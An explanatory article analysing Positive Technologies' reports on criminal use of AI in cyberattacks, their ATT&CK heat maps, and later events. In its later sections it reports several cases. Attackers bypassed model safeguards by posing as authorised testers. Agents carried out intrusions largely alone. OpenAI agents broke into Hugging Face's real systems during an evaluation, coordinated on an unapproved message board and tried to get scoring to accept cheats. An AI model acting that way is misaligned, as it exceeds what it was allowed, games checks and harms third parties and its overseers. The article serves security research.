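# Positive Technologies' research on AI in cyberattacks and Alexey Lukatsky's part in it

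## Who produced the research, and how was it done?

Positive Technologies is a Russian cybersecurity company that sells software for finding weak points in computer networks and detecting attacks on them. It also publishes research on how attackers work, including a 2024 report on how criminals use artificial intelligence (AI). For that report, its analysts made a heat map of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, colouring each entry by how soon they expected criminals to use AI there. They concluded that AI could eventually play a part in 59% of the catalogued techniques. The company redrew the map in 2026. Alexey Lukatsky, a Russian security commentator who has worked for the company, has spoken publicly about AI in cyberattacks.

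### The company and the US sanctions

Positive Technologies said in 2021 that it had over 1,100 employees and that its 2020 revenue was 5.6 billion roubles (about $73 million), 55% more than in 2019. Its products include MaxPatrol SIEM, which gathers event records from across a network and flags suspicious ones, and MaxPatrol VM, which tracks vulnerabilities that a customer has yet to fix. It has run a security conference, Positive Hack Days, since 2011.

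In a second statement that year, Positive Technologies said that 97% of its revenue came from Russia and the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics. An Associated Press report in the Sun Journal named Societe Generale, ING, Samsung and BT among the more than 2,000 customers that the company claimed in 30 countries, but customers outside the CIS can have brought in only about 3% of its revenue. The company also cited a ranking by the market research firm IDC that placed it in the world's top three for yearly growth in sales of SIEM products, a measure on which a small seller can rank high.

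On 15 April 2021 the United States imposed sanctions on Positive Technologies and five other Russian organisations. In its announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021), the U.S. Treasury alleged that the company supported Russian government clients, including the FSB (the domestic security service), and hosted large conventions that the FSB and the GRU (military intelligence) used for recruiting. The announcement included no evidence for the recruiting claim. The sanctions froze any property the company had in the United States and barred Americans from most dealings with it.

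The Treasury accused four of the other five organisations of providing research, development or technical support for Russian cyber operations. It did not make that accusation in its entry on Positive Technologies, but it wrote in a closing paragraph that all the listed companies enable the intelligence services' cyber activities.

Positive Technologies called the accusations groundless. It wrote that no evidence had emerged in almost 20 years of anyone misusing its research, and that it reports every vulnerability its researchers find to the software's maker and keeps it private until a fix is out. It described Positive Hack Days as a forum open to anyone. The statement does not mention the FSB or directly answer the recruiting claim. The chief operating officer, Maxim Pustovoy, attributed the listing to "a misunderstanding and a mistake", as Marrow (2021) reported for Reuters in May. By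 then the company had written to the Treasury's sanctions office and was waiting for a reply. Microsoft, a Positive Technologies partner, said it would comply with the sanctions, according to Redmondmag's *Sanctions for Russian Spying* (2021).

In July the US Commerce Department added the same six organisations to its own blacklist. Freifeld (2021) explained in *US restricts sales to Russian IT security firms, other entities* that American companies now needed a licence to sell to them, which the department seldom grants. Positive Technologies replied that it did not know why it had been listed and that the earlier sanctions had not noticeably hurt its business. This is plausible, given how little revenue it earned abroad. Both rounds of sanctions were controversial. The Record's *Positive Technologies says US sanctions had little or no effect* describes the company as a regular Russian government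 contractor, much like the American firms that sell security tools to Washington, and reports the view that the United States was punishing a private business for the Russian government's use of its tools.

None of the Treasury's allegations concerns the accuracy of the company's published research, and they came three years before its first report on AI in attacks. The company's customer base matters more for judging that report, because it earns nearly all its money in Russia and the CIS and so probably sees mostly the attacks that happen there.

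### The reports

Roman Reznikov, an analyst in the research group of the company's PT Cyber Analytics unit, wrote the 2024 report, which exists in Russian and English. The English edition is undated, but the latest events it covers, including OpenAI's release of its o1 model, are from September 2024. In its 2026 update, the company dates the first heat map to 2024. The Russian edition therefore most likely appeared between September and December 2024, and the translation then or somewhat later.

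In 2025 Reznikov applied the same idea to defence, using D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of countermeasures. Its seven tactics range from modelling one's own network to restoring it after an attack. He sorted the countermeasures into three colour-coded groups. Security tools already used AI in 28% of them. AI could be applied in another 27%, but products were still at various stages of development. The rest had no good use for AI. The first two groups add up to 55%, which is the basis for the claim in Positive Technologies' *Artificial intelligence can be used in cybersecurity tools to cover all phases* that AI is usable in more than half of all countermeasures. The press release goes slightly further than the study by saying that AI products will "soon" cover the second group.

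Reznikov then linked the two catalogues and found that 65% of the attack techniques in ATT&CK have at least one matching countermeasure that could use AI. He did not measure whether those countermeasures stop the attacks. The two maps together also do not show whether attackers or defenders are ahead. A countermeasure counts as using AI once a product does so, which vendors advertise, while an attack technique counts only once somebody has caught a criminal using AI in it.

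Positive Technologies published the 2026 update in Russian as *ИИ в 2026*, whose full title means "AI in 2026: the threat outside and inside". It covers material up to April 2026. The analysts say they kept the earlier method for the heat map. They added a second half about the risks companies create for themselves by adopting AI carelessly.

A larger study followed in December 2026, with the AI Talent Hub of ITMO University in Saint Petersburg. Around 50 authors worked on it for several months, according to SecurityLab's *ИИ в кибербезе*, a post on the investor blog of the company, which is now listed on the Moscow Exchange. They examined 55 real cases of AI use in attacks, compared 27 SIEM products, reviewed AI regulation in 13 jurisdictions and talked to large Russian companies such as VK and Severstal. The plan is to repeat the measurements every year by the same method. Открытые системы's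 *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026), an article from a Russian computing publisher, adds that the authors supplemented the 55 cases with observations of criminal forums and channels. The ITMO figures do not simply continue the heat map, because they count cases and the heat map coloured a catalogue by expected date.

### How the analysts coloured ATT&CK

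MITRE, a US non-profit, built its ATT&CK catalogue from real attacks by APT groups, the industry's term for skilled and persistent intruders who often work for a state. The catalogue is a table. Each column is a tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at one stage, and the cells below it are specific techniques for reaching that goal. Many techniques have sub-techniques.

Reznikov gives the example of the tactic Initial Access, which covers an attacker's attempts to get a first foothold in a network. One technique under it is Replication Through Removable Media. The attacker puts malicious software on a USB drive, somebody plugs the drive in, and the software reaches a computer that may have no network connection. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to extract data or get malicious software running, is another technique under Initial Access.

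The evidence for the heat map included statistics from the company's own monitoring and investigations, such as the share of successful attacks that relied on tricking people. These statistics count a mass mailing as one attack, however many people receive it. Reznikov also drew on academic experiments, including a series at the University of Illinois in which AI agents (language models connected to tools so that they can carry out a task in many steps) broke into websites. Other evidence came from OpenAI's disclosure that APT groups were using its products, and from criminal forums, where sellers advertise AI tools and buyers complain about them.

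The analysts then judged how soon criminals might use AI for each tactic, technique and sub-technique, and marked each with one of five colours.

| Colour | What puts a technique in this group |
|---|---|
| Maroon | Criminals have already used AI in it |
| Red | Published studies and proofs of concept (demonstrations by researchers) show that AI works in it, so criminals may soon try |
| Orange | Criminals could use AI in it in the not-too-distant future, after solving some serious problems |
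| Yellow | AI is possible in theory but out of practical reach for the foreseeable future |
| Grey | AI is unjustified or would bring no significant benefit |

Finally, the analysts counted the techniques of each colour. The headline figure of 59% is the total for every colour except grey, so it includes the yellow techniques, which they considered out of reach.

### Limits of the method

The five colours rest on different kinds of judgement. Maroon and red depend on evidence that an outsider could look up, either a reported case or a published experiment. Orange and yellow are undated forecasts, which are hard to judge right or wrong because a "not-too-distant future" has no deadline. Grey is an opinion about whether AI would be worth the effort.

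All five are expert judgements, and Reznikov gives no scoring rule for them. He does not say how many people rated each technique, how often they disagreed or how they resolved disagreements. The lack of a rule matters in at least one case. He discusses Exploit Public-Facing Application (breaking in through a flaw in a website or another exposed service) under red, as something researchers have shown to be possible. But elsewhere in the report he lists exploiting known vulnerabilities among the things criminals already do with AI, which would make it maroon. Perhaps the analysts had a reason, for instance that the criminals' AI had only helped with preparation, but readers cannot check this.

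The totals also count every technique equally, however often attackers use it. In the company's data on attacks against industry in the CIS, attackers got in by phishing 63% of the time. Reznikov himself says that Hardware Additions, the technique of planting a rigged device in the target's system, is rare. The 59% figure for techniques therefore doesn't indicate what share of attacks involve AI now or will later.

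ATT&CK describes attacks on corporate networks, so crimes against private individuals, such as fake investment advertisements with cloned celebrities or phone calls in a relative's cloned voice, fit poorly into it. Reznikov writes at length about both and regards the manipulation of people as the area where criminals have got furthest with AI. MITRE also keeps revising ATT&CK. In March 2024 it added a sub-technique for attackers who obtain AI tools, and in March 2026 it added a technique for generating content. Such additions could account for part of any change between the two heat maps.

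The largest gap is in the evidence on real attacks. The company estimates that most victims keep quiet to protect their reputation, and says that even firms that investigate incidents cannot work out the true number of attacks. When an attack does become public, the role of AI in it may still be a guess. Investigators have attributed malicious scripts to language models because the code had unusually detailed comments in correct grammar, but a careful human programmer can write those too. The maroon group could therefore be too large or too small, but it is probably too small because unreported attacks are the more common problem.

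An AI developer can instead study how attackers use its own models. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) uses ATT&CK to map 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It records observed behaviour and makes no forecasts, but it covers only Anthropic's users, and only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned. Positive Technologies can look across many AI models and criminal markets, but it rarely sees what an attacker typed into a chatbot.

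### The commercial interest

Positive Technologies sells the kind of product that its research recommends. Reznikov ends the 2024 report by saying that the logical answer to offensive AI is a more powerful defensive AI working on autopilot. Earlier in the report, he gives the example of the company's own MaxPatrol O2, which detects intruders in a network and blocks them automatically. The announcement printed as TahawulTech's *cybercriminals could soon use AI in over half of all cyberattack techniques* is more promotional. In a single quotation, Reznikov tells readers not to panic and then presents MaxPatrol O2, and the last paragraph promotes five more of the company's products. The 2025 defence report follows the same pattern. Its proof that the autopilot works is an exercise called Standoff 13, in which MaxPatrol O2 kept attackers out of a replica of the company's own network.

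As a security company, Positive Technologies gains when customers take the threat seriously, which is a reason to read its framing with care. In its announcement, the company cites a 1,265% rise in phishing in the year after GPT-4's release, then immediately predicts that AI will keep making criminals more capable. In the report, Reznikov credits the figure to another security company, SlashNext, and at first calls mass generation by language models only one potential reason for the rise.

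The company's commercial interest does not make the findings false. Most of the facts come from universities, police cases and other companies, and anyone can check them. Reznikov also includes many findings that would not help the company's sales. He reports that phishing emails written by specialists beat those written by AI, that buyers were disappointed with a heavily advertised criminal chatbot, and that most criminals will not bother with AI while their old methods are still profitable. If the company's interest did bias the results, it most likely affected which techniques were classed as yellow rather than grey, because no outside evidence can settle that choice and each technique moved out of grey raises the headline figure.

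The recommendation has less support than the findings, because the heat map does not test whether defensive AI stops attacks that use AI. Reznikov writes that phishing messages composed by AI require no fundamentally new kind of protection. His other practical advice is to patch vulnerabilities quickly and pay outside researchers for reporting them, and a company could do both without buying an autopilot.

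## What did the 2024 report find and predict?

In 2024 criminals used AI for separate pieces of an attack, such as writing a phishing email or part of a script, while people planned the attack and did most of the work. Reznikov wrote that nobody had yet attributed a whole attack to AI. He expected automation to spread step by step and described its progress on a five-level scale.

### Five levels of AI use

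| Level | What AI does | Where criminals stood in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answers a beginner's questions and comments on the attack plan | Language models already did this well |
| 2 | Helps with particular steps, for instance by writing a script | Exploiting vulnerabilities; making malicious software |
| 3 | Carries out a whole stage of an attack | Gathering information about victims |
| 4 | Carries out a whole attack on a target that a person has chosen | Nobody had got there, but social engineering was close |
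| 5 | Finds its own targets and runs whole campaigns | Nobody had got there |

Social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away data, money or access, got the highest rating. Language models could write the messages, keep up a conversation with the victim and produce text for a fake website, and so cover the entire phishing stage. Reznikov defined automating one stage as level 3, but he rated social engineering higher because AI might start to link stages, for example by researching a victim and then writing an email based on the results. The rating is therefore partly a forecast.

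The evidence on information gathering was more direct. At least five hacking groups used OpenAI's products in 2023 to look up rivals, security tools, intelligence agencies and individual experts. In an experiment at ETH Zurich that October, GPT-4 worked out people's age, income, birthplace and other details from online material almost as accurately as a human specialist, and much faster.

The levels have the same inconsistency about exploiting vulnerabilities as the heat map. Reznikov lists it under level 3, but in the chapter on the subject he puts it at level 2 and expects it to rise only if the most promising tools prove effective. Level 2 fits his evidence better, because the evidence shows fast progress over five months in laboratories but no use by criminals. In February 2024 the University of Illinois team tested ten language models on simple website flaws, and only GPT-4 gave consistent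 results. In April GPT-4 exploited several real flaws that were already public, when the researchers gave it a description of each one. By June the team was using groups of agents, in which one agent planned and another assigned tasks to specialists, to exploit flaws that had no fix.

Malicious software was also at level 2. In real attacks, security companies had found only a handful of scripts that a language model might have written. A beginner who asked a model for malware in general terms did not get working code, and making the output usable took expertise. Developers train their models to refuse malicious requests, but Reznikov found that criminals regularly got around these safeguards.

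### The heat map

The levels describe how much of the work AI does, while the heat map shows how many ATT&CK techniques AI could play a part in.

| Colour | Share of techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maroon: criminals already use AI | 5% | Phishing |
| Red: researchers have shown that it works | 17% | Obfuscated Files or Information (disguising malicious code so that security software misses it) |
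| Orange: possible after serious problems are solved | 20% | Techniques under the tactic Discovery (exploring a network after breaking in) |
| Yellow: possible only in theory | 17% | Studying users' behaviour so that an intruder's actions look like normal work |
| Grey: no real benefit | 41% | Hardware Additions |

The orange and yellow examples are less specific than the others. For orange, Reznikov names a whole tactic, and for yellow he describes an activity without tying it to an ATT&CK entry. He also explains the obstacles to each. An attacker who wanted AI to explore a network would have to train the tool and build it into malware. Analysing behaviour well enough to imitate it is hard even for security companies, which do not have to hide while doing it.

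The four colours other than grey cover 59% of techniques (5 + 17 + 20 + 17), which is the headline figure. Only the first two colours, covering 22% of techniques, are based on something criminals or researchers had done. The other 37% are forecasts, including 17% in which the analysts considered AI "practically unachievable in the foreseeable future". Without that 17%, the total is 42%. TahawulTech's headline that criminals "could soon" use AI in over half of all techniques therefore contradicts the map.

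Positive Technologies also found possible uses of AI in all of ATT&CK's tactics. This is a weaker finding than it sounds, because a tactic can contain dozens of techniques and presumably counts if AI could be used in just one of them.

### Can AI write better phishing emails than people?

Phishing is the main example of criminals already using AI. In the company's data, phishing was used in 34% of successful attacks on organisations in 2023. Reznikov thought AI was best suited to mass mailings. He thought human authors were better for attacks on a specific company or person, and cited two experiments.

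One was a test by IBM in October 2023. ChatGPT produced a phishing email in five minutes with five prompts, while IBM's specialists usually need about 16 hours. IBM sent each version to more than 800 employees of a healthcare organisation, and the human email did better. IBM described the win as the narrowest of margins, which Reznikov leaves out. The click rates were 14% for the human email and 11% for ChatGPT's, according to the ABA Banking Journal. With 800 recipients each, that is roughly 112 clicks against 88, a gap that chance could explain.

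The comparison was also uneven, because the specialists had researched the organisation and built their email around its new wellness programme, while ChatGPT worked only from the general concerns of healthcare employees. The test therefore measured the value of research at least as much as the quality of the writing.

The other experiment was a Harvard study in which AI-written emails were about half as effective as emails designed with expert knowledge of phishing. The description fits *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), in which 30–44% of recipients clicked links in emails by GPT-4 and 69–79% clicked links in emails people wrote using an expert method, a much larger gap than IBM's.

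*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (December 2024) found that fully automated emails and emails by human experts both got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. This time the AI system did its own research, and it found accurate, useful information on 88% of the participants. Reznikov's claim that people write targeted emails better than AI does was therefore out of date at most a few months after it was published.

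### The 1,265% rise in phishing

The report's most striking number, SlashNext's 1,265% rise in phishing emails, has the weakest support. That rise means nearly 14 times as many emails, and Reznikov dates it to the year after the release of "ChatGPT-4.0".

The baseline is wrong, apparently because Reznikov confused ChatGPT with GPT-4. In its press release, SlashNext (2023) measured the increase from the fourth quarter of 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to the third quarter of 2023. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a full year after its release would have ended months after SlashNext published its figure.

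SlashNext's data also do not show that AI caused the rise. The release gives no count of emails written by AI. SlashNext argues that criminals were using tools like ChatGPT when the increase came, which chief executive Patrick Harr called "not a coincidence". The company sells protection against such emails. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on SlashNext’s 2023 report on phishing* (2023) pointed out that SlashNext did not disclose how many emails it had checked to find an average of 31,000 phishing attacks a day. If the company gained customers or improved its detection during the year, its count would have gone up even with no change in the amount of phishing.

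Figures from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that collects phishing reports from its members and the public, show no rise close to 1,265%. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2022* gives 1,350,037 attacks for SlashNext's starting quarter. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2023* (2023) gives 999,956 for the third quarter of 2023, a fall of 26%. However, APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2023* puts the starting quarter at only 888,585, which would make the change a rise of about 13%.

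APWG's "attacks" are phishing websites, whereas SlashNext counted phishing emails, 68% of which were plain-text scams in which the sender poses as a boss or business partner. Such emails often need no website, so a surge in them might not show up in APWG's main count. But the number of separate email campaigns reported to APWG also fell, from over 74,000 in each month of the starting quarter to under 33,000.

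The figure is therefore poor evidence about AI. Reznikov is cautious about the cause at first, but he drops that caution later in the report, where he predicts "similar occurrences as new AI tools emerge".

### Deepfakes

A deepfake is AI-generated audio, image or video that imitates a real person. Positive Technologies sorted the malicious deepfakes it knew of from January 2023 to August 2024 by purpose:

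- 46% tried to manipulate public opinion, and just over half of these appeared during election periods.
- 26% used the likeness of a well-known person to promote a fraud, typically an investment scheme.
- 6% imitated a victim's relative or friend in urgent need of money. One Canadian couple lost $10,000 to a caller with their son's voice.
- 22% had other purposes, such as blackmail, pornography and the unauthorised use of actors' voices.

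The analysts included only cases that led to theft, unauthorised access, damage to someone's reputation or a public outcry. This favours political deepfakes, which are public by nature, over phone calls to private people, who may never report them, so the 6% figure for fake relatives is probably too low.

The best-known case is a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024. A finance employee of a multinational company transferred about $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was the engineering and design firm Arup and that the employee made 15 transfers.

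AI played a smaller part in this case than the sum suggests. According to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong Government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, the police believed that the fraudsters had made the video in advance from public recordings of the officer. Nobody on the call interacted with the employee. The fraudsters opened with a phishing email, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the rest of their instructions by text message. On the five-level scale, AI produced the material for one stage, while people ran the attack. Such reports were still rare, as the reply lists three cases of deepfake fraud recorded by the Hong Kong police between the start of 2023 and the end of May 2024.

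### The predictions

Most of the forecasts are scattered through the report. Six of them are specific enough to compare with later events.

1. **AI as separate modules.** Criminals would add AI to their tools one piece at a time, with each module doing one job next to ordinary software. Reznikov's reason was a shortage of training data. A single system for whole attacks would have to learn from a huge number of complete attack descriptions, and a few dozen reports by professional testers would not be enough. A module for one task needs far less.
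2. **Stages joined into a chain.** Over time the modules would merge into clusters that automate more and more stages, until they cover most of an attack. After that, criminals might let AI look for targets by itself, which is level 5.
3. **More phishing and deepfakes.** Both would increase because both already worked. The company expected more deepfakes against organisations in particular, aimed at employees and at systems that check a person's identity remotely.
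4. **The greatest gains for skilled attackers.** Only experienced criminals would be able to build new AI tools for automating and scaling attacks. Beginners would get help with the basics.
5. **Legal models misused more than criminal ones.** Reznikov never states this as a forecast, but it follows from what he found. Many of the chatbots on sale to criminals were scams, or legal models with a way around the safeguards built in. He also warned that a new model with weak safeguards could set off a surge in crime.
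6. **Attacks on AI systems.** As companies built AI agents into their software, attacks on those agents would increase and move out of the laboratory. His example was Morris II, an experimental worm that spread between AI email assistants by means of a message that made each assistant pass it on.

The second was the boldest of the six predictions, none of which has a deadline. The third was the safest because, by most accounts, both crimes were already growing, but the part about phishing is hard to check, as the dispute over the 1,265% figure shows.

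The report itself includes reservations about the fourth and fifth. Reznikov expected criminals to get hold of AI tools made for professional security testers, which would help less skilled attackers by reducing the knowledge needed to exploit vulnerabilities. He also described three ways a purpose-built criminal tool could spread: a skilled group might develop one and rent it out, somebody might leak a testing tool, or a government might give one to ordinary criminals. Any of these could make specialised tools more important than misused chatbots.

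In a regional forecast, he also argued that even imperfect AI tools could be profitable on a large scale where attackers can still exploit old and basic flaws. In 2022 and 2023, attackers exploited vulnerabilities in 37% of attacks on organisations in Africa, 39% in Asia and 44% in the Middle East.

### What could have stopped the growth

Reznikov gave two conditions under which attackers' use of AI might level off or decline. The first was that the most skilled attackers got nothing significantly new out of AI. They might then stop investing in it, and the rest could not develop the technology without them. His example was WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals that became popular in the summer of 2023. Users on criminal forums reported that it could write phishing messages but failed at malicious code. It closed abruptly that August, and he suspected that its sellers had meant to cheat customers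 from the start. He added that a 2024 survey had found defenders less satisfied with AI as well. Such a plateau would last only until the technology improved enough for a breakthrough, which depended on how fast AI companies progressed.

The other was legal pressure. Writers, artists, record labels and news outlets were suing AI developers for training models on their work. If the courts sided with them, developers would have less data and progress would slow across the industry, including for criminals who adapt legal models. This route is more indirect, and it would not have affected the models criminals already had.

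### The advice

Reznikov concludes that "panicking over AI's potential in cyberattacks won't help." He tells companies to study what the technology can really do and build up their defences before attackers get results. The practical advice includes checking any strange or urgent request through another channel, or asking the sender something an impostor would not know. In July 2024 a question about a recently recommended book exposed a deepfake of Ferrari's chief executive.

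The report's checklist for spotting suspicious emails includes clumsy text and spelling mistakes, which fits badly with its finding that language models can write convincing messages in many languages. By contrast, after its own test, IBM told companies to stop teaching employees that bad grammar is the main warning sign.

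## How have the predictions held up?

Most of the 2024 predictions have come true at least in part. Criminals have built AI into malware, used ordinary commercial models to break into government networks, and attacked the software around AI agents. Automation moved faster than Positive Technologies expected. Its 2026 update, which covers events up to April, still called a fully automated attack hypothetical, but in November the company reported one that AI agents had presumably carried out alone.

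### The two heat maps

| Colour | 2024 | 2026 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maroon: criminals already use AI | 5% | 10% | +5 |
| Red: researchers have shown that it works | 17% | 26% | +9 |
| Orange: possible after serious problems are solved | 20% | 6% | −14 |
| Yellow: possible only in theory | 17% | 19% | +2 |
| Total given by the company | 59% | 62% | +3 |

The four shares for 2026 add up to 61%, so the stated total of 62% probably reflects rounding.

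The total hardly changed, because maroon and red together grew from 22% to 36% while orange shrank by the same 14 points. These figures fit Positive Technologies' description of techniques gradually moving from orange into the other two groups. But the totals don't show where any single technique went, and some may have moved to yellow or grey.

MITRE added techniques such as Generate Content to ATT&CK between the two maps, which may explain a little of the growth in maroon, but not a 14-point shift. ATT&CK has roughly 200 techniques, so each new one moves a share by only about half a point.

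A technique turns maroon after a single known case, so the doubling means that criminals have tried AI in more kinds of activity, not that twice as many attacks involve AI.

Even 10% is probably much too low. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a fuller account of Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, reports that people used Claude for 482 techniques and sub-techniques across all 14 tactics. The study counted what users asked the model to do, whether or not an attack followed, while the heat map requires a real attack. That explains some of the gap, but hardly all of it. Disguising malicious code was still a red technique in 2024, but 64.7% of the banned accounts used Claude for it.

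### AI inside malicious software

Reznikov expected criminals to add AI one module at a time. The clearest case is LameHug, malware that researchers discovered in July 2025. It sent ready-made requests to Qwen 2.5, a freely available language model, through the public service of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The model returned commands, which the malware ran to explore the victim's system and collect information.

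Positive Technologies lists a few more examples of malware that uses AI. PromptSpy, which infects Android phones, sends Google's Gemini a description of the screen and receives instructions for keeping the infected app running. An ordinary script would often fail at this because menus differ from phone to phone. Another Android program, Android.Phantom, uses a small image-recognition model to find advertisements in screenshots of the browser. In each case AI does one job alongside conventional code, as Reznikov had predicted. Such malware was still extremely rare in early 2026.

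LameHug also shows a weakness in his reasoning. He had coloured network exploration orange because an attacker would first have to train a tool for it, but LameHug's makers queried a model somebody else had built instead of training their own. His argument that a shortage of complete attack descriptions would hold back systems covering whole attacks has the same weakness. Attackers have since connected general-purpose models to ordinary hacking tools and covered several stages that way.

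### From single stages to long chains

Between late 2025 and early 2026, attackers stole hundreds of millions of records from several Mexican government bodies. By claiming to be carrying out an authorised security test, they got Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent) and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help them gather information, find vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Positive Technologies notes that standard precautions, such as installing updates promptly and using strong passwords, could have closed the vulnerabilities.

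AI did more of the work in an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Claude Code mapped the victims' systems, broke in through a flaw in a web server, collected login credentials and used them to move through a cloud network. It chose many of its next steps itself. According to Guru and colleagues, a person set the overall direction and directed the final download of the stolen data. This comes close to level 4 on Positive Technologies' scale, where AI carries out a whole attack on a target that a person has chosen.

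The 2026 update nevertheless stated firmly that full automation remained out of reach "even for the most advanced models", and that a person had to steer the AI and do the parts it could not. People did take part in both of the known crimes, but the claim understated what models could do. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to control of a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the same attack.

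Attempted break-ins also increased. Positive Technologies runs a cloud service that protects websites, and in the third quarter of 2026 it recorded 31 million security events with signs of AI use, up from 19 million. Attempts to exploit a vulnerability rose from 1.1% to 5.6% of these events, as SecurityLab reported on the company's investor blog. These figures imply that attempts rose about eightfold, from roughly 210,000 to 1.7 million. They don't measure how many attempts succeeded, and they depend on the company's ability to recognise AI use from web traffic.

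### The attack on a Russian company

On 2 November 2026 Positive Technologies announced that its incident response team had investigated a successful attack on an unnamed Russian company, "presumably" carried out entirely by AI agents. The attackers got in through a configuration error in a service exposed to the internet. About three hours later, they had reached more than ten Linux and Windows machines, and confidential data was leaking from critical internal systems.

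Denis Goydenko, who heads the team, told the news site Lenta.ru that the speed and character of the attackers' actions pointed to AI. They tried several routes through the network at once, made mistakes and corrected them almost immediately. The attack was very noisy, some steps made no sense from a human point of view, and the original configuration error was hard to find by hand. Goydenko told Kommersant that the attackers combined technically difficult actions with simple errors, such as using the wrong command syntax or software component names. According to Positive Technologies, dozens of scripts appeared during the attack and ran on several servers.

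This pattern looks like the work of AI agents. A skilled person rarely gets basic syntax wrong while doing something difficult, and a beginner would be unlikely to move so fast. But the evidence is all indirect, since the published accounts don't name a model or mention any recovered prompts or logs. There is good evidence that agents did most of the work, but less that nobody guided them. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic could see a person step in because it had the account's records. An investigator looking only at the victim's network might have missed it.

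Goydenko said only that the agents "could have" completed the whole chain by themselves, but the headlines in Kommersant and in the company's own announcement described an attack fully carried out by AI agents. Even if the headlines are right, a person may have picked the target, which would make the attack level 4. Nothing in the accounts suggests level 5, where AI also picks the targets.

Other investigators have reported similar crimes. On the same day, CNews published an announcement by the Russian security company Kaspersky about AI-automated attacks on educational organisations in Latin America and Africa. Kaspersky called its analysis the first detailed technical account of a real attack of this kind. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case in which a person's AI agents broke into a company network using more than 50 ATT&CK techniques. Unit 42, the investigation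 arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, learned about the AI from the attacker, who described it during the ransom negotiations. The attacker's account is more direct evidence of AI use than the speed of an attack, although an extortionist has a reason to exaggerate.

### Tests and an accident

Two other events of 2026 show what AI agents can do without a criminal directing them. One was a test on a simulated company network, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December. The network had stronger security than the one in April and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models named in the title took it over in every completed run without human help, which OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

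Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards against malicious use. The test therefore measured ability under favourable conditions. A noisy attack like the one in Russia would be easier to stop in a network with alert defenders.

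The other was an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to find out why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on a message board nobody had approved. About 1,200 agents used the board. In his summary, Greenblatt writes that the agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats.

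The accident is better evidence than the test in one respect, because Hugging Face was a real company with real defences. But the agents had relaxed safeguards and far more computing power than most criminals could afford. Neither event shows that criminals have carried out such attacks, though both make the company's account of the November attack more plausible, because they show that agents can get through a whole network without a person guiding each step.

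### Phishing and deepfakes

The update quotes an estimate by the security firm DeepStrike that 16 times as many deepfakes appeared in 2025 as in 2023. This covers deepfakes in general, so it doesn't test Reznikov's narrower forecast of more deepfakes against organisations. Positive Technologies describes impostors who get past remote identity checks and applicants who use a false face to get hired, but gives no count of such cases. It also found an established market for deepfakes. Sellers on criminal forums charge $20 to $200 for a minute of fake video, while commercial sites charge $10 to $20. The forum prices are higher partly because the videos carry no watermark.

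The evidence on phishing is more mixed. The training company Hoxhunt estimated that AI wrote about 4% of phishing emails in 2025, with a jump to 40–50% around Christmas and New Year. According to the update, nobody can count such emails exactly, because a good one looks like a human's work. Among the accounts that Anthropic banned, use of AI for phishing fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the study, while its use inside networks that attackers had already entered increased. None of these figures shows whether the total amount of phishing grew.

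The update also cites Microsoft data showing that 54% of recipients click on links in AI-written phishing emails, 4.5 times the rate for emails written by people. These numbers match those from the December 2024 experiment, in which human experts did as well as AI, so the comparison shows only that AI beats careless scammers.

### Do skilled attackers gain most?

In 2026 Positive Technologies repeated its view that professional groups get the most out of AI, and expected this to last for several years. One of its own cases doesn't fit this view well. An attacker whom Amazon's researchers judged to be only moderately skilled used AI to compromise more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect the edge of company networks. He relied on exposed ports and weak passwords rather than clever exploits, and used CyberStrikeAI, a free framework that others had built. Reznikov had expected that only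 experienced criminals could build new AI tools, but less experienced ones can download them.

Talos, the research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, reached a conclusion close to the company's. Its researchers collected the logs that AI tools leave on attackers' computers, and so could read what the attackers had typed. Talos found that existing skill largely determined the result:

- A man with little understanding of programming had a model write software for flooding websites with traffic. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to run it on. The model began to object only after it had delivered the basic functions, and he then struggled to get faults fixed.
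- A Brazilian operator of modest skill had AI try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, without a single successful login.
- One capable group divided its operation among more than a dozen specialised agents and broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

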